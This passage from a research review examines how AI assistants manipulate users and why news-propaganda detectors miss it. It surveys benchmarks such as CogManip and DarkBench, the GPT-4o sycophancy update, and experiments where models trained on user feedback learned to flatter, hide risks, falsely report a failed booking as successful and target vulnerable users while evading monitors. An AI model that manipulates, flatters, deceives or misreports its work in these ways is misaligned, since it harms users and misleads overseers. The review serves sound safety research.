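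A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief. Shen and colleagues ran prompts from four earlier detection frameworks on all 1,035 conversations, but eight of the nine resulting scores barely correlated with the size of the belief change (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. This is a hard test, because people also change their minds in honest conversations and the measure counted movement in either direction. The detectors may still have recognised manipulative language, but their scores can't be used to estimate how much a conversation influenced someone.

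In spoken conversations, too, a model's techniques are a poor guide to its effect on opinion. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 616 people, most of whom talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. A control group recorded their own views instead. Compared with that group, a model with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough" on an 11-point scale, and a model told to defend "not far enough" moved them 0.96 points. The model reframed the user's points in 98% of conversations and warmly validated the user in 94% to 99%, with little difference between conditions. A monitor therefore couldn't use the presence of these techniques to identify which conversations shifted opinions more.

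When told to argue that feminism had gone too far, the model addressed the stated reasons of 91.7% of users who agreed with that claim, but only 24.5% of those who disagreed. A classifier that reads only the model's words would miss this, because a reply that doesn't address an objection can look reasonable on its own. The experiment used a single topic and a model that OpenAI has since retired, and good arguments for the assigned side may simply have been harder to find.

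Tactics can also change as a conversation goes on. The four-turn dialogues in *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour, began with attempts to define the issue, moved to fabricated information and false authority, and ended with emotional blackmail and encouraged dependence. A monitor that sampled only opening replies would miss most of the emotional pressure. One that scored each turn separately could detect individual tactics but not how an early definition of the issue supported a later demand. Ordinary conversations may not follow this sequence, since the benchmark was designed to study manipulation.

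### Influence that depends on what the user disclosed

Dana's assistant could bring up her regret only because she had mentioned it. Luettgau and colleagues measured the effect of such personal information by giving GPT-4o access to participants' demographic details and questionnaire answers in half of the advice conditions. In these conditions, 77.7% of people reported following the advice, against 73.6% in the others. The number of suggestions, adjusted for the length of the conversation, did not differ, so a monitor that only counted suggestions would have missed the increase. The experiment doesn't show that the personalised advice was manipulative. The increase may well have been a benefit, since people with the personalised version also reported higher well-being.

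Other results on personalised persuasion are mixed. In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), access to client profiles improved the performance of ten models by an average of 18.24%. However, language models played the clients, and a simulated client built from a profile may respond to that profile more predictably than a person would. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reviews human studies, including one in which messages matched to people's personalities were significantly more influential and a larger political one in which personalisation added little. I expect the effect to depend heavily on what the model knows about the user, because a regret she has just confided is much more useful for steering her decision than her age and political party.

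Some effects may develop only over several conversations. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model every day for five days. One group's model remembered earlier sessions, another's had a summary of an intake survey, and the third's had no personal information. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. The study measured perceptions and advice-seeking, not manipulation. But if trust builds up over days, the same recommendation could influence someone more on the fifth day than on the first, and the difference wouldn't be visible in its wording.

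### What the reply leaves out

News annotators couldn't mark card stacking from the text alone, but in a conversation the user's question gives some basis for deciding what is missing. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) defines selective withholding as answering part of a request while leaving out a known material fact. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, so detecting the omission requires comparing the answer with the question and with what the speaker knew.

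Stored preferences can make such gaps more common. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, each with two or three critical facts that a good answer should include. One user has an attached garage and asks where to put a generator out of the rain. "Under an eave or awning" answers the question but omits the danger of carbon monoxide. Cahyono kept the question and the user's circumstances fixed and added one line to the assistant's memory, "Prefers short, simple answers". The share of answers that missed a critical fact rose for every model:

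| Model | No stored preference | "Prefers short, simple answers" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Shortness alone doesn't explain the gaps, because one 23-word answer from Gemini to the generator question still included a warning about distance.

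Answers can also miss critical facts when the user hasn't stated a preference. In another condition, users mentioned in an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The models saved this as a general trait, and their later answers on other topics missed critical facts 3 to 14 percentage points more often. Some of that increase came from simply having had an earlier chat. Compared with the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek.

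The preference for short answers also affected advice on choices that depend on the user's own values, such as whether to take a train or a plane with small children. The models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 3% to 38% of answers when the preference was stored, but almost never did so with neutral memory. A bare "Take the train" is a fine reply to someone who wants a quick decision today, but it is harder to defend when the only reason for its brevity is a remark the user made weeks ago about something else.

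Most of these omissions are probably not manipulation in the usual sense, because the models seem to be following a preference too literally. But the user can end up as badly informed as if someone had hidden the warning on purpose, and a detector of propaganda techniques would not flag the answer in either case.

Existing models also have trouble with omissions in news. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested models that read both text and images on news previews, and found that standard models often missed previews that misled by leaving something out. Reasoning models caught more of these cases but raised more false alarms. The two language models that graded Cahyono's answers had a much easier task because they received the user's saved facts, the question and a list of what the answer had to include. Even so, they agreed on only 82% of the critical items, a kappa of 0.63. A monitor of live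 conversations might have the question and the saved facts, but someone would still have to write the list of what each answer must include.

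## Flattery, dependence and other tactics missing from news taxonomies

An assistant can omit information, flatter a user, make her feel inadequate, or encourage her to bring it every decision. A detector trained on the 18 news techniques of Da San Martino and colleagues or the 23 of Piskorski and colleagues has no category for any of these tactics.

### Five lists compared

Researchers who study conversations have drawn up their own lists of tactics. Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025), in *ChatbotManip*, took seven from the philosopher Robert Noggle, expecting ordinary people to recognise them easily. *CogManip* lists 15 strategies, based partly on earlier research into deception, gaslighting and sycophancy in language models. PUPPET, a taxonomy by Shen and colleagues, lists 17 tactics and treats the speaker's hidden aim separately from them.

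| Tactic | 18 news techniques | 23 news techniques | Noggle's seven | CogManip's 15 | PUPPET's 17 | News counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoking experts or officials | Appeal to authority | Appeal to authority | – | Authority faking | Authority | Yes |
| "Everyone is doing it" | Bandwagon | Appeal to popularity | – | – | Bandwagon | Yes |
| Evasive wording | Obfuscation | Obfuscation | – | Obfuscation | – | Yes |
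| Appealing to group loyalty | Flag-waving | Flag-waving | – | – | In-group appeal | Yes |
| Raising fear | Appeal to fear | Appeal to fear | Fear enhancement | Part of two strategies | Fear or threat | In part |
| False urgency | – | Appeal to time | – | False urgency | Scarcity | In part |
| "Your friends will think less of you" | Bandwagon | Appeal to popularity | Peer pressure | – | Peer or status threat | In part |
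| Guilt | – | – | Guilt-tripping | Part of emotional blackmail | Guilt | In part, in a later list |
| Making users doubt themselves | – | – | Gaslighting | Fact denial, perspectival subversion | Gaslighting | No |
| Negging (making users feel bad about themselves so that they comply) | – | – | Negging | – | Shame spirals | No |
| Emotional blackmail | – | – | Emotional blackmail | Emotional blackmail | – | No |
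| Pressure to return a favour | – | – | Reciprocity pressure | – | – | No |
| Flattering the user | – | – | – | Sycophantic feedback | Flattery | No |
| Agreeing with a known mistake | – | – | – | Sycophantic answers | – | No |
| Encouraging dependence | – | – | – | Dependency | A hidden aim, not a tactic | No |
| Attacking an opponent | Name calling, doubt and others | Five attacks on reputation | – | – | Moral outrage, in part | News lists only |

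Techniques with similar names can differ, as appeal to time and false urgency do. The example of appeal to time in *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy* comes from Martin Luther King's call to "make real the promises of democracy", which sets no false deadline. CogManip counts urgency only if the panic is groundless, so an annotator has to know whether an offer really ends tonight. *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy* also includes guilt under appeal to pity, and its example is a plea to a jury to acquit a man for the sake of his ten children. A guilt-tripping assistant instead makes the user feel guilty for refusing the assistant's request.

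A news writer who uses the doubt technique questions a politician's competence, while gaslighting makes the listener question her own. Fear appeals overlap more, but Noggle's version uses a fear the target already has. For example, "You did mention your father's heart attack" may frighten one user and mean nothing to others.

A news-trained detector could catch some flattery by accident. Loaded language includes positive words, so "You're an absolutely brilliant writer" might be labeled as loaded language or exaggeration, though "That's a thoughtful question" probably wouldn't be. The definition of name calling also covers flattering labels, but only for the object of the campaign, such as a candidate, not for the reader.

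The rules for marking passages are also hard to apply to conversations. Piskorski and colleagues tell annotators to mark the smallest piece of text that triggers a technique, and to count a fear appeal as a justification only if the text contains or implies what the fear is meant to justify. An assistant could raise a fear in its second reply and recommend a product in its sixth, so an annotator who saw only the second reply might not know what the fear was meant to justify. If dependence develops over weeks, there may be no single passage to mark.

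New labels can also be hard to apply. Contro and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators on 100 conversations. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59 for peer pressure, but only 0.24 for emotional blackmail and 0.17 for negging. Alpha can be low just because a label is rare. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rarity, was 0.76 for emotional blackmail and 0.50 for negging, so negging seems to be the harder of the two to recognise.

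### Why mass media have little use for these tactics

Most of the tactics missing from news taxonomies need a relationship with one person. A columnist can't use emotional blackmail, because he has no friendship with the reader to withdraw and wouldn't know if the reader refused. To pressure someone to return a favour, you must first have done them one, and encouraging them to depend on your advice works best if you can answer their own questions.

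Negging works best when the speaker knows what the listener feels insecure about. In one dialogue GPT-4 wrote for Contro and colleagues, a user mentions that her meetings keep drifting off the agenda. The assistant suggests that this can give the impression of "not quite hitting your stride as a leader", and that the premium version would change that. She says she wants people to see her as an effective leader, and agrees to upgrade. None of the assistant's sentences contains an insult, and a newspaper advertisement couldn't respond to her answers this way.

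Mass media have partial equivalents of these tactics. A politician can flatter a crowd by saying that the people of this town are too clever to fall for the other side's lies. The flag-waving label covers some of this, since Piskorski and colleagues define it partly as extolling the pride of a group. The columnist's remark that only a fool would leave the water utility with City Hall is close to negging, though a news annotator would probably mark it as name calling. A radio host whose listeners feel they know him can urge them to trust no other source. These appeals have to fit thousands of people at once, so they can't refer to what one listener said yesterday.

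Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that bystanders often witness flattery between people and can ridicule it. A chatbot's praise usually reaches only the user, so nobody else can ridicule it.

### Flattery, sycophancy and dependence

Flattery is praise that goes beyond what a person or their work deserves. Du and colleagues note that each statement in it may be accurate, because a flatterer can leave out the faults. To recognise flattery in a reply, a reader therefore has to know something about what the assistant is praising.

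Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the cost of accuracy or the user's interest. It includes flattery, as well as agreement with factual errors, bad plans and exaggerated feelings. One way to test for it is to change only the user's stated opinion and see whether the model's answer changes with it. Du and colleagues describe models that give a counter-argument and then abandon it when the user pushes back. They attribute this to training that favours agreement, not to calculated self-interest.

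Dependence is a condition of the user. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, distinguish ordinary emotional reliance from overreliance, which is compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy. A user who can no longer choose a meal without consulting a chatbot depends on it, while one who talks to it every evening may simply enjoy it. An assistant encourages dependence when its replies make dependence more likely, for example by disparaging other sources of help.

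Flattery, sycophancy and dependence can each occur without the others. An assistant that tells a user she is far too intelligent to believe her own theory is flattering her while disagreeing. An assistant that drops a correct answer after the user objects is sycophantic, even if it offers no praise. A user can also come to depend on a blunt, accurate assistant that never flatters her and never discourages her from asking anyone else.

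Benchmarks classify these tactics differently. CogManip counts excessive praise and empathy as sycophantic feedback, and agreement with a known error as sycophantic answers. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reserves "sycophancy" for dishonesty that reinforces the user's existing views and puts ingratiating behaviour under "user retention". A model can therefore score low on sycophancy in DarkBench and high on sycophantic feedback in CogManip.

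### How CogManip tested 13 models

Each of CogManip's 1,000 scenarios describes a user with some weaknesses and a problem to discuss. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro generated most of them from hand-written examples, and people then screened them. There are 200 in each of five areas: emotional support, choices near the limits of the rules, civic issues, shopping and life planning. In one example, someone about to retire must choose between safe savings and a higher-return investment whose risks are hard to judge.

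Thirteen models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, played the assistant for four turns per scenario, producing 13,000 dialogues. GPT-4o played the user in every dialogue and also scored each dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of the 15 strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

The assistant's prompt gave it a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. It had to write out its strategy before each reply and could never mention the goal to the user. The results therefore show what models do when told to steer a vulnerable person. They can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary assistant manipulates.

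The most frequent strategies were sycophantic feedback, tactical deception (pretending to share the user's goals) and strategic sandbagging (posing as neutral while steering), each averaging above 3 points. On the judge's scale, scores from 1 to 3 are weak and those from 4 to 6 are moderate. Dependency, obfuscation and perspectival subversion (blaming a problem on the user's sensitivity or narrow outlook) averaged between 2 and 3. The rest averaged below 1.

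The prompts probably explain much of this ranking. Tactical deception and sandbagging both consist of hiding an aim, which the assistants were told to do. The judge's instructions also gave "one extra empathetic sentence" as an example of covert manipulation and said not to give a score of 0 lightly, so a reply that was merely kind could get a few points for sycophantic feedback.

None of the 13,000 dialogues contained fact denial (flatly contradicting what users say they experienced) or doubling down (defending an error after the user has pointed it out). CogManip attributes their absence to safety training. The zero counts are fairly convincing for these dialogues because the judge had instructions to look for even faint signs. But a chatbot can double down only after the user points out a mistake, and the simulated users may rarely have done so in four turns.

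Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points in total, and each scored significantly higher than all nine other models. These four also ranked high in general ability. But GPT-5.4 was about as capable and scored lower, so greater ability doesn't always come with more manipulation.

### Correlations with the simulated user's resistance

The judge also rated how well the simulated user kept an independent judgment, from 0 (complete surrender) to 1 (full independence). For the analysis, CogManip averages the scores of each model in each of the five areas, which gives 65 data points. The correlation between total manipulation and resistance was −0.89. Some of the results for individual strategies were:

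| Strategy | Correlation with resistance | Change in resistance per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional blackmail | −0.81 | −0.061 |
| Dependency | −0.73 | −0.033 |
| Feint and bait (conceding a minor point to win the main one) | −0.65 | −0.120 |
| Authority faking | −0.61 | −0.126 |
| False urgency | −0.59 | −0.037 |
| Fabrication | −0.57 | −0.108 |
| Sycophantic answers | −0.47 | −0.043 |
| Sycophantic feedback | −0.33 | −0.033 |
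| Strategic sandbagging | +0.34 | +0.026 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. On that basis, emotional blackmail accounts for about 66% of the variation in resistance and sycophantic feedback for only 11%. Flattery was common but had a fairly weak link to users giving in. Authority faking has the steepest slope, but its average score was below 1, so a whole extra point would be a large increase.

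There are good reasons to doubt that these figures describe people. GPT-4o played the user and was instructed to waver with a 30% to 60% probability whenever the assistant hit one of the user's weaknesses, so part of the drop in resistance was scripted. The judge also scored the strategies and the user's resistance in the same response, with resistance last. Having just listed several manipulative strategies may have made it more likely to rate the user as less independent. And if simulated users gave in more easily when they wanted emotional support, any strategy common in those conversations would seem more powerful than it was.

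Fourteen human annotators scored 1,680 of the dialogues, with two people reading each one. After CogManip rescaled each annotator's scores to the same average and spread, their correlation with the judge's scores was 0.459. This suggests that the judge and the annotators responded to some of the same things, but their scores share only about 21% of their variation. Some annotators used totals from 0 to 120, while the judge mostly stayed between 20 and 40. The rescaling removes any difference in overall level, so the check can't establish whether an average of 3 for flattery is too high or too low. It also compares only total scores, so agreement on flattery alone could be better or worse.

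The judge read the assistant's written strategy as well as its replies, which helps to identify an aim, often the hardest part of judging manipulation. But the rules for eight of the 15 strategies, including the three most frequent, refer to the model's written reasoning. A monitor that sees only the conversation can't apply those rules as written. Even a monitor with access to a model's reasoning might find no strategy there, because these assistants wrote one on instruction and other models may not have that instruction.

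### The effect of changed system prompts

CogManip also tested how much the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to a model, affected the results. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 repeated the scenarios under two new conditions, for another 4,000 dialogues. In one, extra instructions pushed the assistant to steer the user towards an option, prolong the conversation or increase dependence. In the other, it had to give objective, complete information and respect the user's autonomy. DeepSeek-V3.2's average scores changed as follows:

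| Strategy | Extra pressure to steer | Instruction to respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | +0.70 | −1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |
| Fabrication | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| Authority faking | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Feint and bait | −0.23 | −0.39 |

The simulated user's resistance fell under pressure and rose under the protective instruction. With GPT-5.4, it hardly changed in either condition. An operator's instructions can therefore make a large difference to one model and very little to another. A monitor that can read the system prompt has useful evidence that may not appear in the replies.

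The protective instruction also raised DeepSeek-V3.2's scores for sandbagging, obfuscation, perspectival subversion and tactical deception. CogManip suggests that the model was responding more cautiously. If so, the judge probably scored some honest neutrality as feigned. The positive correlation between sandbagging and resistance fits this explanation, since a user given a balanced answer has less to resist.

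### DarkBench and companion chatbots

DarkBench tests for dark patterns, a term from web design for features that manipulate users against their own intentions. Kran and colleagues wrote 660 prompts meant to elicit six such patterns and collected one reply to each prompt from each of 14 models. Three language models judged the replies. User retention appeared in 77% of the relevant conversations and sycophancy in 13%. Retention ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

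These models are now old, and the prompts were designed to provoke the behaviour, so the percentages don't estimate how often it occurs in normal use. The name "user retention" is also somewhat misleading. The judges checked single replies for attempts to create a sense of friendship, and the benchmark didn't measure whether users came back.

Later benchmarks address companionship more directly. *INTIMA* (2025) sorts replies into those that reinforce companionship, such as by presenting the assistant as better company than people, and those that maintain boundaries, such as by suggesting that the user talk to a person. *CoMPASS* (2026) uses multi-turn conversations to measure whether models reinforce parasocial behaviour, in which a person treats a one-sided bond as a relationship.

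Companion apps can also emotionally blackmail users without threatening them. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that some apps keep users from leaving by simulating the AI's own distress. Users then have two reasons to stay: their own attachment and a wish to look after the companion. The closest news technique is the appeal to pity, but newspapers usually evoke pity for other people, and readers can stop reading without seeming to hurt anyone.

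Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding any that consisted only of role-play. At least one behaviour associated with overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. Visible harm, such as distress or damage to other relationships, appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

Most conversations with signs of overreliance therefore contained no visible harm, although a transcript can't show everything that happened in the user's life. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety measures should respond to recurring patterns instead of isolated signs. The volunteers may also differ from other users, since only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to share their chats.

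The study measured what users did, not which tactics the chatbots used. A user who writes that the chatbot is the only one who understands her shows a sign of dependence, but the chatbot may have encouraged it, discouraged it or had nothing to do with it. A manipulation detector would have to examine the chatbot's replies before and after that message.

### Deserved praise, comfort and invitations to return

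Suppose a student pastes in an essay and the assistant calls its opening excellent. This is useful feedback if the opening is excellent but flattery if it is poor, so a detector needs the essay and some standard for judging it. Researchers can also give the assistant a weaker version of the essay and see whether the praise changes.

Praise can be deserved and still be manipulative. In PUPPET's example of flattery, the assistant tells users that they make smart decisions and will therefore see the value of an offer. The compliment may be true, but it isn't a reason to buy anything. Accurate praise like this is not flattery by the definition above, so a detector that checked only whether praise was deserved would miss it. The detector would also have to check what the assistant asks for next and whether it uses praise in place of a reason.

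Comforting replies are harder to judge. A user writes that nobody cares about her, and the assistant replies, "That sounds very lonely. I'm glad you told me." Du and colleagues distinguish empathy, which involves understanding someone's feelings, from sycophancy, which validates them uncritically. The reply acknowledges her loneliness without agreeing that nobody cares. CogManip's judge might still give it a point or two if the assistant had a hidden goal.

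Shen and colleagues contrast supportive advice for a lonely user with a reply that mentions she is introverted and offers the chatbot as "the one place you come to". That reply is worrying even on its own, but whether other replies are harmful depends on what the user has said before. Suggesting that she call her partner usually helps her stay in touch with people, but it could be dangerous if she is afraid of him. A detector would need her account of the people in her life, and enough earlier conversations to tell whether the assistant regularly steers her away from them.

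"Come back tomorrow and we'll do some more" is good advice from a language tutor, because people learn vocabulary better in short, regular sessions. INTIMA would count it as retention if the assistant were trying to keep the user engaged beyond what her question required. CogManip's rule for dependency is more specific, with signs such as withholding concrete help for two or more turns or belittling help from elsewhere. That rule would not flag the tutor, but it would flag an assistant that spreads a user's tax form over a week when it could finish the form today.

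To tell them apart, a detector would need information about the user's goal and whether the assistant could have helped her sooner. The operator's instructions would also help, especially if they set a target for daily visits. If those instructions are unavailable, a monitor could compare conversations over several weeks and check whether the invitations stop once the user can manage on her own.

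## A known author whose incentives come from training

"Come back tomorrow" can be good teaching or a way to keep a user engaged, depending partly on why the assistant wrote it. News researchers have a similar problem with a columnist's motives, and they usually use the outlet's rating as a proxy.

### Outlet labels and a single source

Readers can also try to infer an author's intent from the text. In *Propainsight*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2024) had annotators read 79 news articles and state the intent behind each in one sentence. Only one annotator did each task, so we can't tell from the study how often two readers would have named the same intent. Liu and colleagues then had language models guess the intent and automatically scored how similar the guesses were to the annotators' sentences. Every model scored between 0.84 and 0.88, so the measure may hardly distinguish good guesses from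 bad ones. For another 1,090 articles, Liu and colleagues chose the intent first and had GPT-4 write the article to fit it.

An outlet's rating is even less useful when every text has the same source. Suppose one assistant answers four users on the same afternoon:

| User's question | Assistant's reply | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this rash need a doctor? | Lists the signs that would make it urgent | Yes |
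| What do you think of my plan for a café? | Praises the plan and ignores that the rent exceeds the expected sales | No |
| Which of these phone contracts is cheaper? | Adds up both correctly and names the cheaper one | Yes |
| How do I cancel my photo storage? | Warns that cancelling deletes all photos at once, although the company keeps them for 90 days | No |

A label based on the source has to be the same for all four replies. A rater who trusts the assistant will miss both bad replies, and one who distrusts it will wrongly flag both good ones. When every text comes from one source *s*, P(*y*|*s*) = P(*y*), so knowing the source predicts a bad reply no better than the overall share of bad replies does. A source rating could still help someone choose between two assistants.

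The two bad replies may also have different causes. The praise for the café could come from training that rewarded praise, without anyone wanting this user to hear it. The false warning could come from an instruction that somebody at the storage company wrote.

### The argument from intent

If nobody wanted the praise, it may seem wrong to call it propaganda. The argument goes like this:

1. Propaganda requires a deliberate aim, as O'Donnell and Jowett maintain.
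2. A model's replies come from training, and the model may have no deliberate aims.
3. Therefore its replies can't be propaganda.

Du and colleagues support the claim about models, arguing that AI systems lack conscious goals.

The conclusion is still too strong. A model may lack aims, but this isn't certain, so its replies could still be propaganda. Even if a model has no aims, people can use it to produce propaganda for their own, as they can with a printing press. The operators of the pro-Russian websites used a language model in much the same way.

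Whether a model has aims of its own depends on what "intent" means. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. This doesn't require consciousness. In principle, researchers could test for intent by changing how the system's actions affect a person and checking whether it adapts its behaviour to keep its influence. But researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it is enough.

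A reply that isn't propaganda can still be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, without settling on a single definition. The café reply could have all of these except intent. The model had an incentive if its training rewarded praise, the influence is covert if the user doesn't know about that reward, and she is harmed if she signs the lease.

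Each feature has its difficulties, though. A system can have an incentive and never act on it. Judging harm requires a view of what would have been better for the user, and covertness depends on what she has to be unaware of. Leaving out intent also makes the definition very broad. A system trying random behaviour during training might mislead someone once, by accident, and still meet the other three conditions.

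Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be covert. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She can see exactly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk considers this manipulation because it is careless about reasons. By his definition, a manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons for it. A model without aims would not meet this definition.

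Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, explains manipulation by a system's function instead of its aim. A system can manipulate if its function is to influence people and it doesn't use its method for the purpose of revealing reasons to them. The café reply qualifies if the model praises the plan because praise won approval in training, whether or not it helps the user judge the plan. A reply full of sound arguments could qualify too. Klenk discusses a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she expects them to work.

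This definition can therefore count replies as manipulative without any intent, but it may count too many. The correct answer about phone contracts also came from training that rewarded replies people liked. It would be manipulative if training rewarded it only for pleasing people, but nobody can tell from the wording whether training also rewarded it for being correct. Klenk considers avoiding too broad a classification of generative AI as manipulative a key challenge.

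### How training can increase agreement

Many companies train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the reply they prefer from each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the assistant more likely to produce replies that score well.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse when this process makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of a reply *y* to a prompt *x* is

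π_new(*y*|*x*) = π_old(*y*|*x*) × exp(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*

Here *r* is the reward, and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards over staying close to the original model. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In a simple case, every agreeing reply to a prompt has the same reward, and so does every correcting reply. Let *q* be the share of comparisons in which raters prefer agreement. A standard reward model then gives agreement a reward that is higher by ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), and training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

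new odds = old odds × (*q*/(1 − *q*))^β

Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time (odds of 2 to 3) and raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons, so *q*/(1 − *q*) is 1.5. Agreement rises to 50% when β is 1, to 60% when β is 2 and to 77% when β is 4. A fairly mild preference among raters can thus nearly double the rate of agreement, even if no one intended to train the model to flatter.

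The same process reduces agreement if raters prefer corrections. It has little effect if the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, because training has few such replies to make more likely. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, the rewards for agreeing and correcting replies often differed, and the direction of the difference predicted how the model's behaviour changed. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level.

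Ratings from real users suggest that the risk exists in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations for their potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their view of reality. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where a distorted view of reality had actually taken hold, but well below average where the distortion had affected users' value judgements or actions. People may notice a decision they regret more easily than a false belief. Training on such ratings could therefore discourage some harms while encouraging others.

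### Training on simulated users' feedback

An early experiment showed how far this can go. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Before training, it behaved safely in nearly all cases. The experiment covered four kinds of conversation:

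| Conversation | What the simulated feedback rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim the booking had succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | Replies after which the user took the action | To leave out the risks |
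| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

Several versions of Google's Gemma 2 developed similar problems. Williams and colleagues had built feedback that rewarded harmful replies, so the results show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real users give it.

For the therapy-style conversations, they then reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful replies to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The harm would barely show in the model's average rating. A monitor that read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

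Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were little help, because the trained models often scored no worse on them than the original model. When only 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the scores showed no difference.

When Williams and colleagues had a model reason before replying, its written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This could be evidence that the model planned to manipulate users for their supposed benefit, but a model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so it doesn't reliably show the model's aims.

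### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the problem and started restoring an earlier version the next day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI first explained the model's sycophancy by saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, this account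 can't establish how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, the automated tests looked good and most signals from trial users were positive. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. Users' approval was a poor check for sycophancy because a sycophantic model behaves largely in ways that please users.

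*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users saw sycophancy as a business decision to keep people engaged, while only about 0.05% of the discussion named RLHF as the main cause. OpenAI's own account can't settle whether the sycophancy was deliberate, though the quick reversal suggests that the company didn't want this much flattery.

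An unintended effect can also become deliberate later, as when a company learns that a reward increases flattery and keeps the reward because flattered users stay longer. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who holds that manipulation requires only an aim and recklessness about the means. On that view, a company that never checked whether its reward increased flattery could also be manipulating its users.

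### Hidden instructions from an operator

The storage company's false warning is easier to classify. If someone there told the assistant to discourage cancellations by any means, the reply serves a deliberate aim whether or not the model has aims of its own. Changing the instruction may also fix the problem, whereas praise that comes from training may require retraining. But a monitor that reads only replies may be unable to distinguish an instruction from training as the cause, as Jiang and colleagues found in their customer-service experiment.

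A definition can also fit one of the two causes better than the other. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. This clearly covers the storage company but may not cover the café reply, because in that case nobody chose an objective and then hid it.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen and colleagues measured how hidden instructions affect people's beliefs. They gave GPT-4o one of five kinds of incentive: to increase dependence on AI, to put productivity above well-being, to collect personal data, to sell something, or to influence what people believe about a topic. Each had a harmful version and a beneficial one. For example, someone who asked "Should I start investing?" might get an assistant secretly promoting risky investments.

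Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For the investment question, the statement was that investing more money, even at high risk, is generally beneficial. In half of the groups with a hidden incentive, the assistant had access to the participant's personal profile.

The assistants with a hidden incentive also received three randomly chosen manipulation tactics, so comparing them with the two groups that had no hidden incentive measures the combined effect of the incentive and the tactics. Comparing the harmful and beneficial versions reduces this problem, since both received tactics. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which hidden incentives alone were nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies.

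### Predicting how far beliefs moved

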